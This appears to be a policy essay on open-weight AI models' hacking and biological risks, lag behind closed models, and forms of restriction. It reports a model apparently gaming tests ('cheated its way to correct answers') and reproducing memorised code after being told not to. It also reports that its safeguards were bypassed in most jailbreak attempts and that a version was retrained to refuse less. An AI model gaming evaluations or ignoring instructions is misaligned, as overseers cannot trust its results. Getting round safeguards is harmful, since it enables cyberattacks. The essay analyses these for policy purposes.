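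Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would retrain it and tested how dangerous it could become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained one version to be as capable as possible on tasks related to biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges. Both performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the "High" level of danger in OpenAI's safety rules.

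OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also considers whether the release would make open models as a whole more capable in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it retrained the model with its own tools, which was a harder test than checking whether the released version refused bad requests. The comparison with other open models is less reassuring, because each new developer can make the same comparison with the last model released, and capability could rise with every release. OpenAI's fixed "High" level avoids this problem, as long as the company does not move it.

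### Hacking: from patches to exploits

Marginal risk is easier to see in hacking. Working out an attack from a published security fix used to require expertise that few people had. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built eight working exploits on its own. Given 21 patches to the core of Windows and no source code, it produced eight complete attacks that gained full control of the system.

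Open-weight models can now do similar work cheaply. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of the model combined two known flaws into an exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computation.

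A criminal who wants similar help from a closed model has to get past its safeguards and the company's monitoring, so much of the marginal risk of GLM-5.3 comes from people whom closed developers would turn away. Such people seem interested. A security consultant told Axios that users of Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the safeguards of GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). But forum talk is weaker evidence than a documented attack.

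The same abilities help defenders. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix onto millions of computers, and an attacker can exploit any one that hasn't been updated. This is a good reason to give defenders a powerful model first, but not to keep it from everyone else indefinitely.

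### Can developers make open weights safe?

When developers release a model's weights, they permanently lose control over how people use it, as Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Mistakenly releasing a dangerous model is therefore worse than mistakenly delaying a harmless one, because officials can allow the harmless model out a month later but can't withdraw the dangerous one. A developer's tests before release also show only what people can do with the model at that time, and someone may later find a better way to retrain it.

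The permanence of an open release matters less for hacking than for biology. A downloaded model stays the same while software companies fix the flaws it can find, so it gradually becomes less useful to attackers. Instructions for making a pathogen do not become outdated in the same way.

The safeguards on recent open-weight models have been weak even before anyone altered the weights. In Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that comparison, but others found much the same weakness. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 hacking scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3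 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Safeguards also barely hindered AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Stronger refusals would help only until somebody edited the weights. Anthropic's researchers made a version of GLM-5.3 that refused less and still did most of its normal work.

A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model instead of training the model to withhold it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, with documents about biological dangers removed from the data for some versions. The strictest filter used a list of blocked terms and removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage.

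The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. Safeguards added after training usually withstand much less. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training text, so a well-funded attacker could train the models on more. The models could also still use dangerous information in the prompt, for example from a web search.

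Filtering is less promising against hacking because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* credits all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, and says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Filtering the original training data would not have prevented those gains, unless the filter had removed so much that the model also became bad at programming.

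### How far behind are open models?

Restricting closed models gives defenders time only until an open-weight model can do the same things. Researchers estimate that delay by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases.

| What the researchers measured | When they published it | How far open models lagged |
|---|---|---|
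| Epoch AI's general index | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI's general index | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI's hacking tests, open models from January to September 2025 | July 2026 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI puts the four-month lag at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap shows no clear trend across all the tests, since open models fell slightly further behind in general ability while catching up in AISI's hacking tests. AISI gives a range of four to seven months because GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short, specific tasks, but only a model from almost seven months earlier on a simulated attack on a whole company network.

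Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model could match Mythos Preview's hacking ability between August and November. AISI warned against relying on this kind of projection, because its tests could not show whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anyone could therefore download the model less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

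GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were nearly equal on one test, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google Chrome. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Broader tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, which would be around January or February, before Mythos Preview. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed only three of the 13 multistage attacks at least once. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate evaluations, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. In a separate test of finding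 flaws, Irregular found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successes it examined, so that test may overstate GLM-5.3's skill.

By the end of October, the prediction had partly come true. Open-weight models could turn a known flaw into an exploit within the predicted time, but published tests did not show that they could carry out a whole attack.

The best closed models had also improved in the meantime. In July, AISI and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit on an average of 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. On the simulated company network, the best American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17.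 Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Are a few months enough?

Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software during their head start with Mythos Preview, according to Fasano and colleagues. This is the best evidence that a head start of a few months can be useful. But finding a flaw does not protect anyone until users install the fix, and the Firefox exploits show that a fix can help attackers if it becomes public before the update is ready. Mozilla could close that gap by releasing its updates sooner, but a hospital will need much longer to install fixes on equipment that it cannot easily switch off.

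Delaying an open release by a few months would achieve little in biology, where defences can take years to develop. AISI warns that its estimate for hacking does not cover other abilities. If a future model could reliably help people make a biological weapon, the developer would have to keep the weights closed until better defences existed, and governments would have to stop others from publishing an equivalent model.

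Restriction might also lengthen the lag. If Chinese developers train partly on the answers of American models, as two House committees believe, keeping a model from the public deprives them of some training material. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the general public, yet GLM-5.3 still matched it on one test, so that case gives the idea only limited support.

### Four kinds of restriction

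| Form | What it controls | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Who gets a model first | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected defenders | Gains little once a similar open model appears |
| Licensing | Whether a developer may release a model | No federal example | Officials must judge the danger in advance |
| Securing weights | Who can copy a closed model | The third of the 2023 commitments | Doesn't apply to weights that developers publish |
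| Slower development | How soon new abilities appear | Amodei's proposals of September 2026 | Needs competitors to take part |

Staged access is the mildest of these and the only one that the federal government has tried on a large scale, through the June 2026 order. It can be temporary or permanent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai let security partners examine its model for two weeks and then released the weights to everyone, while OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register to use their best hacking models. Two weeks is enough to fix a few urgent flaws but not to protect most of the world's software. It is still more early access than developers of open-weight models have to give under the June order, since White House officials have reportedly exempted them from review.

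A licence would let officials stop a dangerous release instead of only learning about it. It would need a new statute, and officials would have to define which models it covers, which is hard. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so a threshold that counted only pre-training compute would have treated the two alike, even though GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on exploit tests. Erben and colleagues had warned that this kind of progress would defeat compute thresholds.

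Testing would catch such a model, but a licensing office would then have to decide how much hacking ability is too much, when the same ability helps Mozilla repair its browser. An official will be blamed if he approves a model that later causes a disaster, but few people will notice the repairs that never happened because he refused one. He therefore has a personal reason to refuse or delay. A law could reduce this problem with deadlines, published criteria and a right of appeal, much as the FRONTIER Act would do for emergency orders.

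Securing model weights is the least controversial form of restriction, because it protects the developer's property as well as the public. Every other restriction on closed models relies on it, since a government's decision about which hospitals should get a model first means little if a foreign intelligence service already has a copy.

Some people in the industry want to slow down the development of new capabilities as well as their release. *Pacing the Frontier* discussed the idea in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for it in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.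 Evaluators would make it easier to check whether a company had kept a promise to slow down, but their presence alone would not slow development.

A slowdown that covered only the leading American companies would gradually erode their lead. If they halved their pace while open-weight developers four months behind kept theirs, the followers would catch up after eight months, and defenders would have no head start. The result would be better if the followers depended on copying the leaders, because they would slow down too. Amodei's call for international cooperation addresses this problem, but American companies have less influence over that than over the rest of his plan.

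### Foreign developers and theft

An American licence would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3. In June, intelligence and security leaders of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models were months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported the warning just after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which some people were already comparing with Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

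This objection is strongest against a ban on American open-weight releases. The best open models for hacking are already Chinese, so a ban would leave criminals with the same tools and give American companies fewer alternatives to Chinese models. The objection is weaker against staged access to the best closed models, because those are American and still ahead. Z.ai's delay suggests that Chinese developers share some of the worry, so an agreement on testing before release is conceivable.

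Theft of a model's weights could suddenly end a head start. Wang and colleagues found that most companies publish little about how they protect their weights, so outsiders cannot tell how likely theft is. A stolen model is still less dangerous than a published one if the thief keeps it secret, and a spy agency has little reason to share it widely with criminals. In that case, restriction could still protect a bank from ordinary fraudsters, but not from a foreign state.

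### Incumbents and outside scrutiny

Restriction can protect large companies from competition as well as the public from harm. Anthropic, which published the most alarming study of GLM-5.3, sells closed models that compete with it, and that is a reason to check the study's results. So far, other tests support its main points about weak safeguards and growing hacking ability, but they do not show that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview overall.

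A licence would probably be harder for small developers to get than for large ones. If officials required the kind of test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, a start-up would have to retrain its model to be as dangerous as possible in two fields. OpenAI did this with what it calls its "field-leading training stack", and few start-ups have anything similar. CAISI could remove much of this disadvantage by running the tests for them at public expense. CAISI would need more staff to do this, and it would need a firm deadline because a start-up that waits six months for a result may run out of money.

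Closed access also makes it harder for outsiders to check what companies claim. CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Epoch AI all published findings on GLM-5.3 within about two months of its release, and they did not need Z.ai's permission because they could download the weights. Irregular found that the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code after being explicitly told not to. AISI also uses open weights for some of its safety research.

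A developer of a closed model can choose its testers, set the terms and keep the results private. The government does not publish the results of its reviews under the June 2026 order either. A restriction policy could offset this loss of outside scrutiny by giving independent researchers secure access to closed models, including versions without safeguards, and letting them publish their findings once the developer has had time to fix any urgent flaw.
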